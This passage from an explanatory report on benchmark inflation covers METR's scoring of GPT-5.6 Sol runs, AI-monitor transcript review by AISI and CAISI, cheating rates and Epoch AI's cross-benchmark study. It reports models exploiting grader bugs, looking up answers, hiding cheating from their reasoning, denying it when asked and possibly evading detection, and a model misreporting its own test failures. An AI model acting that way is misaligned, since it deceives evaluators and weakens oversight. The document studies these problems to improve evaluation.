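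Adding stricter tests would reduce this error but could again cause correct solutions to be rejected. When Rajan had a model write extra tests for faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the official solution. Adding them all unchecked would have made some tasks impossible to pass. For each of the 23 vulnerable V2 tasks, Rajan supplies a test that the official solution passes and the wrong one fails. Such a test can still be too strict, because another correct solution might fail it.

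### Replacing SWE-bench Pro

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro instead of repairing it. In mid-June 2026, before OpenAI's second audit, it swapped the benchmark for DeepSWE in its index of coding systems because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder reports that the index score of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, rose from 65 to 76. This put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73, even though neither model had changed.

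DeepSWE avoids some of the problems of reusing old bug fixes, but its tests still have gaps. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of code at a time from the official solutions to 106 DeepSWE tasks. On 36 of the tasks (34%), at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks. That rate is much higher than Rajan's 8%, perhaps because tests are more likely to miss an omission from a good solution than a solution that is wrong throughout. Some of the removed code may also have been unnecessary.

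The replacement was soon dropped too. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three benchmarks for version 2.1 of the index, and neither SWE-bench Pro nor DeepSWE is among them.

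## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of runs with cheating

Repairing a benchmark helps with future runs, but evaluators must also decide how to score runs in which a model has already cheated. The evaluation group METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do. It estimated about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if it counted the runs with cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

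### The 50% time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to finish as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person 2 hours and another 8 has a length of 4 hours. AI models then attempt each task several times. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

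The horizon comes from a logistic curve, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Slightly rearranged, the formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. A model with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1 should pass two-thirds of 1-hour tasks and one-third of 4-hour tasks. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable.

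Repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one, because a model often gets the same result each time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The precision of a horizon estimate therefore depends mostly on the number of different tasks near the horizon.

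METR's suite had few tasks that were long enough for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks, of which 31 take 8 hours or more. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the method needs tasks that a model fails. Without them, METR can't tell at what task length the model's success rate falls to one half. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours.

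### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

For this suite, METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. It then calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
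|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating runs as failures, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The largest is nearly seven working weeks, which is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

The choice of scoring rule also changes the ranking. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Either of the other estimates would put it well ahead of Opus. The earlier GPT-5.4 had a smaller version of the same problem. gentic.news reports that its horizon was about 5.7 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, below Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and 13 hours when they counted as successes, above it.

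Other choices in the calculation affect the estimate much less. When METR fitted a range of reasonable curves to Opus 4.6's results, the highest estimate was about 1.5 times the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest.

METR still had to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, so it used other evidence, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

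### What the model would have done without cheating

An evaluator who treats the horizon as a measure of capability has to guess how the cheating runs would have ended if the model had worked honestly. Counting them all as failures assumes that the model would have failed every time, much like giving zero credit for leaked questions, while counting them as successes assumes that it would always have passed. Even discarding them assumes that the model would have passed as often as it did in its honest runs on tasks of the same length.

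The best guess depends on why the model cheats. Suppose it attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly four times, and cheats the other six times because it gets stuck. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a score of 40%, which is its honest success rate. Discarding the cheating runs leaves four runs, all successful, for a score of 100%.

Now suppose that the model cheats in six of the ten runs before trying to solve the task, and that it succeeds in two of the other four. We have no reason to think the six runs would have gone differently from the other four, so the best estimate of the model's success rate without cheating is 50%, the result of discarding the six. Counting them as failures gives 20%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. A reviewer who noted whether the model cheated at the start or after a long attempt could choose between these treatments run by run.

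Discarding runs also removes the most data from the long tasks, where METR already has the least. After METR removed the cheating runs, several informative long tasks had no results left. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so the long tasks provide most of the information about where its success rate falls to one half. Without those results, the upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours.

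The standard rule correctly measures how often the model delivers an honest solution, since a customer gets no useful work from a run in which it cheated. A low estimate is also the cautious one on a leaderboard. The rule is less suitable for judging danger, because a model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly, and the resulting low estimate can be falsely reassuring in a safety test.

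### An example with five long tasks

A small example shows how a few runs can change the horizon so much. Suppose a model passes 90% of a test's many 1-hour tasks and attempts each of its five 16-hour tasks once. It passes one of the long tasks honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on the other three.

With only two task lengths, the logistic curve passes exactly through both success rates. The horizon in hours is then

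h = 16^k, where k = ln 9 / (ln 9 − ln o)

The 9 is the odds of passing a short task (90% to 10%), and o is the odds of passing a long one. The table shows the horizon for each assumption about the three cheating runs.

| Assumption about the three cheating runs | Long tasks passed | Horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| All would have failed | 1 of 5 | 5.5 |
| One would have succeeded | 2 of 5 | 10 |
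| Two would have succeeded | 3 of 5 | 30 |
| All would have succeeded | 4 of 5 | 1,830 |
| Discarded | 1 of 2 | 16 |

Changing one run from failure to success adds about 5 hours to the 50% time horizon at the top of the table and 1,800 hours further down. If the model passes 80% of the long tasks, its success rate has dropped by only 10 points while the tasks have become 16 times longer. The curve is then so flat that it reaches 50% only at a task length far beyond any in the test.

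Discarding the three runs gives a moderate horizon of 16 hours, but that number depends on the results of two tasks. The horizon would be about 1 hour if the model had failed both, and there would be no finite horizon if it had passed both, because its success rate would then not fall with task length. METR's real suite has many tasks of intermediate length, which constrain the curve better, but it also has too few very long tasks.

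Stricter scoring can even raise the estimated horizon. Suppose the model passes three of the five long tasks, and its success rate on the short ones drops from 90% to 80% after reviewers find cheating. The curve becomes flatter, and the horizon rises from 30 to 50 hours. METR found the same effect in real data. When it treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the improved results lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9.

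A handful of tasks can change a model's horizon this much without any cheating. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%. But it cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of four tasks from a set on AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

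### Running the test again

An evaluator can repeat a cheating run under conditions that make cheating less likely, instead of guessing how it would have ended without cheating. METR believes that the instructions in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating the rules clearly in the prompt and closing loopholes in the tasks. If the model then doesn't cheat, the evaluator can observe how often it succeeds, as Cursor did when it reran SWE-bench Pro with the answers out of reach.

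Evaluators have to set the number of new runs in advance. The model in the earlier example solves a task honestly in 40% of runs and otherwise gets stuck and cheats. An evaluator who repeats each cheating run until the model doesn't cheat will get only successes and report 100%. If clearer rules make the model give up honestly when it is stuck, the new runs will have the correct success rate of 40%.

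Stricter instructions also change the test slightly. A cautious model may avoid even legitimate shortcuts, which would lower its score. Earlier models were tested under the old wording, so a fair comparison would require rerunning them too. A full METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Some models may also ignore the new rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models in its tests sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

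Repairing the task is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But a repair may change how long the task takes people, so that the old human time no longer applies. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to cheat on. It changed the human time for 26 of the updated tasks. It also added 73 tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, so estimates from the old and new suites should not appear on the same chart without a warning.

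When cheating depends on an outside source, evaluators can measure the effect of cheating directly by blocking that source. *Background*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cites a Scale AI test in which models had looked up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

### How reviewers find cheating

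All of these treatments require reviewers to find the cheating runs first, because any they miss count as successes. In the example with five long tasks, a reviewer who caught two of the three cheating runs and counted them as failures would report a horizon of 10 hours instead of 5.5 hours.

A transcript records everything a model wrote and did during a run. Reading every transcript takes too long, so evaluators use AI models to pick out suspicious ones. METR searches with language models and keywords, and its staff also look for suspicious transcripts themselves. Several people then check each flagged run and decide whether to change its score.

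CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a more formal system, in which three AI models review each transcript. They receive the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples. Each reviewer reports what it found, cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. A run counts as cheating if the average confidence is at least 5. The reviewers also mark whether the cheating led directly to a successful solution, since only those cases inflate the score.

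AISI uses a single AI monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. For published capability results, AISI's staff also review transcripts. To the best of AISI's knowledge, it has missed no successful cheating in those results.

Asking models whether they cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is not much more reliable. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, from June 2025, described cheating as easy to detect because models openly stated their strategies. A year later, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

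The reviewer's ability also matters. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model monitored another for signs of a hidden second task. How often it detected them depended on the relative strength of the two models. This is a problem for testing a new leading model, because the available reviewers may be weaker than it is.

### Published cheating rates

Hamin and Edelman found their highest rate of successful cheating, 4.8%, on CAISI's internal test of attacks on security flaws. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the rate was 0.3% of transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of transcripts showed a successful lookup and 0.2% showed the model succeeding by exploiting the grader.

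AISI's July 2026 figures are higher, partly because they include unsuccessful attempts to cheat. They come from cybersecurity tests with 475 runs per model. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1 |
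| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR found among public models, but its rate in AISI's test seems ordinary. The standard error of each rate is about 1.5 percentage points even if all the runs are independent, so the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart. A model's cheating rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model, so nobody can use AISI's 12.6% to correct a METR score.

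The two agencies also define cheating differently. AISI counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the scope of the task or explicitly against the rules. CAISI counts any solution that defeats the purpose of the test, even if no rule forbids it.

Both agencies call their rates lower bounds, because reviewers miss some cases. CAISI's system works mainly from a list of known kinds of cheating, and a new kind may not fit the list or may receive low confidence ratings. But reviewers can also flag honest runs. If r is the true rate of cheating, d the share of cheating runs that reviewers catch and e the share of honest runs that they wrongly flag, then

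observed rate = d × r + e × (1 − r)

If AISI's monitor caught 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, an observed rate of 12.6% would mean a true rate of about 14.7%, so the published rate would be a lower bound. This reasoning is less safe for CAISI's lowest rates. If its reviewers wrongly flagged just 0.3% of honest runs, they would report a rate of 0.3% on a benchmark where no model had cheated. Rates that low are lower bounds only if people have checked the flagged runs and removed the false alarms.

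Even a low cheating rate can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. The five tasks of 16 hours or more make up about 2% of METR's suite, so a model that cheated only on those would have an overall cheating rate of about 2%. Yet its horizon could be 10 hours or 100 depending on how those runs were scored. On a benchmark that reports the percentage of tasks passed, the same runs could add at most about 2 percentage points.

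Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend across the models it tested and suspects that training methods matter more. CAISI cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who altered benchmarks so that no honest solution was possible and any pass meant the model had cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often. However, models may behave differently when they can succeed honestly.

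The newest models seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a December 2026 benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan that gives models opportunities to cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had rates of 4.1%. Several models from other developers, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates above 10%.

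If these low rates carry over to capability tests, the three ways of scoring will give more similar results. But METR warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean models had learned to avoid detection. Evaluators could check for this by having people read a random sample of the runs the AI reviewers had cleared.

### METR's longer tasks in November 2026

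METR has since changed its tasks, and its new measurements appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With more long tasks, each cheating run has less effect on the time horizon, and an evaluator who discards some runs still has others to use.

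Evaluators still have to decide how to count cheating runs when tasks are longer, and the longer transcripts take more time to review. On some of the open-ended tasks, people judge the work. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A model can't benefit from a flaw in an automatic grader on such tasks, but expert judgement is too expensive for thousands of runs.

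## Epoch AI's estimate of inflation across many benchmarks

Each correction described so far deals with one benchmark. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have looked for inflation across many benchmarks by checking whether models seem more capable on benchmarks that developers advertise than on others. This requires a common scale, because 40% on one test may be a better result than 90% on another.

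### A common scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steeper when the tasks are similar in difficulty.

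Adding the same number to every C and D would not change any prediction, and the scale's units are also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and the units by giving WinoGrande, the common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Suppose models X and Y take WinoGrande and a harder test, while model Z takes only the harder one:

| | WinoGrande (%) | Harder test (%) | Capability |
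|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Model Y | 82 | 27 | 1.5 |
| Model Z | – | 73 | 2.5 |

On WinoGrande, capability is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which is ln(73/27), or about 1.0, for X and about 1.5 for Y. On the harder test, the same logarithm is about −2 for X and −1 for Y. The logarithm rises by 1 when capability rises by 0.5, so the harder test has a slope of 2, and Y's score then gives a difficulty of 2.0. Z's score of 73% on the harder test implies a capability of 2.5. Z never took WinoGrande, but the formula predicts that it would score 92%.

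Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues used the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The values were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI uses the same method, in different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *GPT-5.2* page lists a score of 155 for that model and 173 for the best model so far.

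### Reported and unreported benchmarks

To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. The unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. They compared these nine with the ten unreported benchmarks that had results for the most models.

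They then estimated each model's capability once from each set. The two estimates are comparable only if one benchmark appears in both sets and fixes the scale, so the researchers gave each benchmark this role in turn and averaged the results. (The paper refers to 20 such anchors, although nine and ten make 19.)

Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at their main estimate of 0.55 units a year it is a little over a fifth (0.12/0.55 = 0.22). They may have used the faster pace of 0.69 units a year that they found after April 2024, which gives about a sixth. Either way, 0.12 units is small compared with a year's progress but large enough to affect rankings, since the ten best models in late 2025 were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

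The researchers also checked whether chance could produce such a difference. For each anchor, they split the other benchmarks at random into two equal sets, measured the difference in the same way, and repeated this 100 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22. Ho and colleagues therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores selectively. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work and employs two of the five researchers, though the code is public.

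### Why this doesn't rule out inflation

The difference of 0.12 units could be due to chance, but it may still be real. If the random differences follow a bell curve around zero, a one-sided p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.16 units. The 95% interval for the models' advantage on reported benchmarks then runs from about −0.2 to 0.4 units, so the data are compatible with no advantage or with one worth about nine months of progress. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of benchmarks, a difference of 0.12 would be significant with about 120 benchmarks instead of 19.

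The choice of data also made inflation harder to find. The paper's dataset includes GSM8K and MMLU, where other researchers have found some of the clearest signs of inflation, but both are too old for this test. Ho and colleagues also avoided models that were heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, because these would distort the scale. That makes sense for measuring progress, but it excludes some of the models most likely to have inflated scores.

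The definition of "optimized for" is also coarse. If any developer reports a benchmark even once, it counts as optimized for in every model, including those from developers that never mentioned it. Two of the nine reported benchmarks were designed to resist inflation, since LiveBench regularly replaces its questions and FrontierMath keeps most of its questions private. Developers may also have tuned models on a benchmark but not reported it because the scores were disappointing.

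Targeted training can raise scores on both sets, just as training for GSM8K could also raise scores on GSM1k. For example, training on synthetic bug fixes to prepare for SWE-bench Verified might also help a model on GSO-Bench, an unreported benchmark that tests whether models can make software run faster. This would shrink the score difference between the two sets.

The formula can hide inflation that all models share. Suppose leaked items raise every model's score on the harder test in the example above by as much as an extra half unit of capability would. Models X, Y and Z now score 27%, 50% and 88%. The formula still gives them capabilities of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, but it lowers the test's difficulty from 2.0 to 1.5, as if the test were easier. Ho and colleagues estimated the difficulties separately for each set, so an equal boost to all models on the reported benchmarks would hardly have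 changed their result. The GSM1k comparison had much the same limitation.

An average can hide inflation that is concentrated in a few models. If one model in twenty gained a full unit from leaked questions and the others gained nothing, the average advantage would be 0.05 units. A model like Baidu's ERNIE, which recited most of several tests, would therefore barely affect the result.

The study is evidence against the more extreme view that advertised scores are almost useless for predicting how a model will do on other tests. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains an average of 81% of the variation between models, using a single capability value for each model. If developers had each greatly inflated a few different scores, the formula would have predicted those scores badly.

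The formula makes some bad predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images. Specialising in code would be useful to a programmer if the extra points carry over to new coding tasks, but the formula can't show whether they do.

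### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Another way to check benchmark scores is to give models ordinary work and have people grade it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so these scores don't mean that the two models could do 65% of the work unaided.

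In November Epoch AI tested the next versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

One possible explanation is that Astra's benchmark scores are more inflated than Fable's. The change since October partly fits this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra on another index that combines many benchmarks. Yet its average on Epoch AI's work tasks was the same as its predecessor's, assuming the two rounds are comparable. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* says that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will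 reward but often misjudges what the user wants. If so, automatic grading would overstate its ability more than grading by people would. Cheating is a less likely cause, because Astra cheated less often than Fable in Gray Swan's tests.

The other explanation is that the index and the work tasks measure different things. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which limits them to tidy tasks with clear answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same criticism of tests that a machine can mark pass or fail. In October the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding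 about the models. A mathematics problem with one correct answer wouldn't test that kind of judgement.

A model with a higher overall index score can also be weaker in a particular subject. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee breaks down the scores of the earlier versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra's overall lead depended on other subjects, including mathematics, where it scored a record 170. An employer who needs little mathematics could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 despite its lower index score.

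GPT-6.2 Astra does better on other tests of professional work. It came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering. OpenAI's own results put it 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, so the comparison isn't quite even, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Still, if Astra were good only at benchmarks built from short, tidy questions, it should have trailed on these tests too. Which model does better seems to depend on the kind of work.

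Some of the 17 points may also be luck. If the November round had about 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

The more likely main explanation is that the tests measure different things. Designing a chart for Epoch AI is a different kind of task from a FrontierMath problem, so a model can do worse at it without its benchmark scores being inflated. But both explanations could be true, and Hong and colleagues name both easily graded tasks and training to the benchmark as reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Evaluators could tell the two apart by giving both models new, automatically graded tasks of the kinds in the index. If Astra fell well behind Fable on those, its old scores were probably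 more inflated than Fable's. If they still tied, the gap at work would have to come from something the index doesn't measure.

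## When a partial correction is worth its cost

Testing models on fresh tasks or removing leaked questions takes money and staff time, and none of the corrections described so far removes every source of inflation. Anyone who relies on scores to make a decision has to judge whether an imperfect correction is worth paying for. Its value depends on whether it changes the decision:

value = P(right change) × gain − P(wrong change) × loss − cost of the work

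P(right change) is the chance that the correction leads to a better choice, and P(wrong change) is the chance that it leads to a worse one. A correction that doesn't change the choice is worth nothing to the person choosing, even if it is accurate.

### A company buying a coding model

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that benchmark scores have become a routine part of model selection.

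Suppose a company is choosing between two coding models at the same price. Model A scores 76% and model B scores 74%, so it would buy A. Each extra percentage point of real capability would save the company $10,000 a year. A correction has a 20% chance of rightly switching the choice to B, for an average gain of 5 points, and a 10% chance of wrongly switching it, for an average loss of 3. The expected gain is

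0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7 points

or $7,000. If the correction takes 100 hours of work at $100 an hour, it costs $10,000 and isn't worth doing. A company ten times the size would gain $70,000 from the same work. It could even afford something like the 404 hours of repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, which would cost about $40,000 at that rate and still left tests that accept wrong solutions.

The correction adds little if the company plans to try both models on its own code anyway, because the trial would probably reveal a bad choice. It also adds little if B scores 50%, since no plausible correction would put B ahead.

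Some buyers need an accurate score as well as an accurate ranking. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team so that the model can sort incoming bug reports. If the model's real capability is 55%, the reorganisation is a mistake even if every rival model is worse.

### A safety threshold

For a safety threshold, only the model's level of capability matters. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose capability on a dangerous task is 75% or more. Unnecessary safeguards would cost $2 million, and leaving out necessary ones would cause an expected $100 million of harm. The safeguards are therefore worth having whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 2%.

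The model scores 80%. A correction lowers this to 72%, with a standard error of 4 points. The adjusted score is below the threshold, but there is still about a 23% chance that the true capability is above it, if the error follows a bell curve and there is no other evidence. Dropping the safeguards would save $2 million but cause an expected $23 million of harm, so the developer should keep them. The correction would change that decision only if the adjusted score were below about 67%.

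When a developer uses a benchmark score to decide whether a model needs safeguards, a correction that leaves some inflation in the score errs on the side of caution. Removing too much is dangerous because it can make the model look less capable than it is, so a developer shouldn't drop safeguards based on a score that marks every leaked question wrong or counts every cheating run as a failure.

If the raw score is so low that the developer would leave out the safeguards, removing inflation can't change the decision. The developer should instead look for faults that lower the score, such as a poor harness or tests that reject correct solutions.

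Inflation shared by both models also matters more to a safety team than to a buyer. An extra 6 points on both scores wouldn't affect a buyer's choice between A and B, but it could put either model on the wrong side of a safety threshold. Comparisons like GSM1k mainly show differences in inflation between models, so they are more useful to buyers than to safety teams.

### A correction that reverses the ranking

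A partial correction can also do harm. Suppose model A's capability is 70 and model B's is 68. Leaked questions add 6 points to A's score, and targeted training adds 6 to B's.

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 70 | 68 | A by 2 |
| Raw score | 76 | 74 | A by 2 |
| Corrected for leaks only | 70 | 74 | B by 4 |
| Corrected for targeted training only | 76 | 68 | A by 8 |
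| Corrected for both | 70 | 68 | A by 2 |

The raw scores are too high but put the models in the right order. Correcting only for leaks makes A's score exactly right but reverses the order, so the buyer picks the worse model. However, it also cuts the average error in the two scores from 6 points to 3, which helps someone who has to compare each model's score with a threshold.

Economists call a general version of this problem the theory of the second best. An economy has to meet several conditions to reach its best outcome. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions can't be met, for instance because a monopoly charges too much, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, as the encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best* explains. Lipsey says in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that the result applies to any objective, and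 *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation so that other fields can use it.

Lipsey gives an example with three goods. The first has a 10% tax that the government can't remove, and the second has a tax it can change. The best tax on the second good is 4.8%, because a tax on only one good distorts people's choices between the two. Abolishing the tax on the second good helps only if that tax is above 9.8%, about twice the best rate.

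The benchmark example has the same pattern. If A's score is inflated by a points and B's by b points, the error in A's lead is a − b. Removing only A's inflation changes the error to −b, which is smaller in size only if a is more than twice b. If B's 6 points of inflation remain, the comparison is most accurate when A's score is also inflated by 6 points, and removing A's inflation helps only if it is more than 12 points.

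### When correcting one source helps on average

An evaluator usually doesn't know how much score inflation remains. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who don't know which way to move should follow the rule that would be best in an undistorted economy, because a wrong move does more harm than a right one does good. Lipsey replies that this reasoning supports keeping whatever policy is already in place. For benchmarks, that would mean not adjusting the raw scores.

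But evaluators often know something about the likely errors, and this can be enough to decide. Let D be the difference between two models' inflation from leaks, R the difference in their remaining inflation, and e the error in the estimate of D. The error in the gap between the models is D + R before the correction and R + e after it. If e averages zero and is unrelated to R, the correction reduces the average squared error when

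mean(D²) + 2 × mean(D × R) > mean(e²)

In the ranking example, D is 6, R is −6 and e is zero. The left side is 36 − 72 = −36, so the correction makes the comparison worse.

If leaks and other inflation are unrelated and D averages zero, the middle term disappears. The correction then helps as long as leaks differ between models by more than the error in measuring them. Suppose D and R are each typically about 4 points in size. A correction with a measurement error of 3 points reduces the typical error in the gap from 5.7 points to 5.0, while one with a measurement error of 5 points raises it to 6.4.

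A developer that is careless about leaks may also train heavily for benchmarks. The two kinds of inflation would then tend to favour the same model, and correcting for either would help more than if the two were unrelated. If developers instead use one as a substitute for the other, the correction may do harm. If D and R average zero and are equally variable, even a perfect correction for leaks makes comparisons worse on average when the correlation between D and R is below −0.5.

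Removing some inflation always makes a single score more accurate if the remaining errors also raise the score and the correction doesn't remove too much. If faulty tests lower the score, removing the inflation helps only if the inflation is more than twice as large as the tests' effect. If a model can get the same answers either from memory or by looking them up, blocking only one of these routes may cost money and leave the score unchanged.

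### Giving a gameable score less weight

A user can also respond to gaming by relying less on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight to give data that people can manipulate, such as credit scores or school test results. Applied to benchmarks, their model says that a score is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the model's capability, γ is the developer's skill at gaming, and m is how easily anyone can manipulate the score. The weight β is how strongly the score affects the user's decision, for instance how much business to give the developer. The more the score counts, the more developers game it.

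The user wants the amount of business to match capability as closely as possible. To simplify, set m to 1, measure η and γ as differences from their averages, and assume that they are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. If developers expect the weight b, they add bγ to the score. The user's average squared error is then

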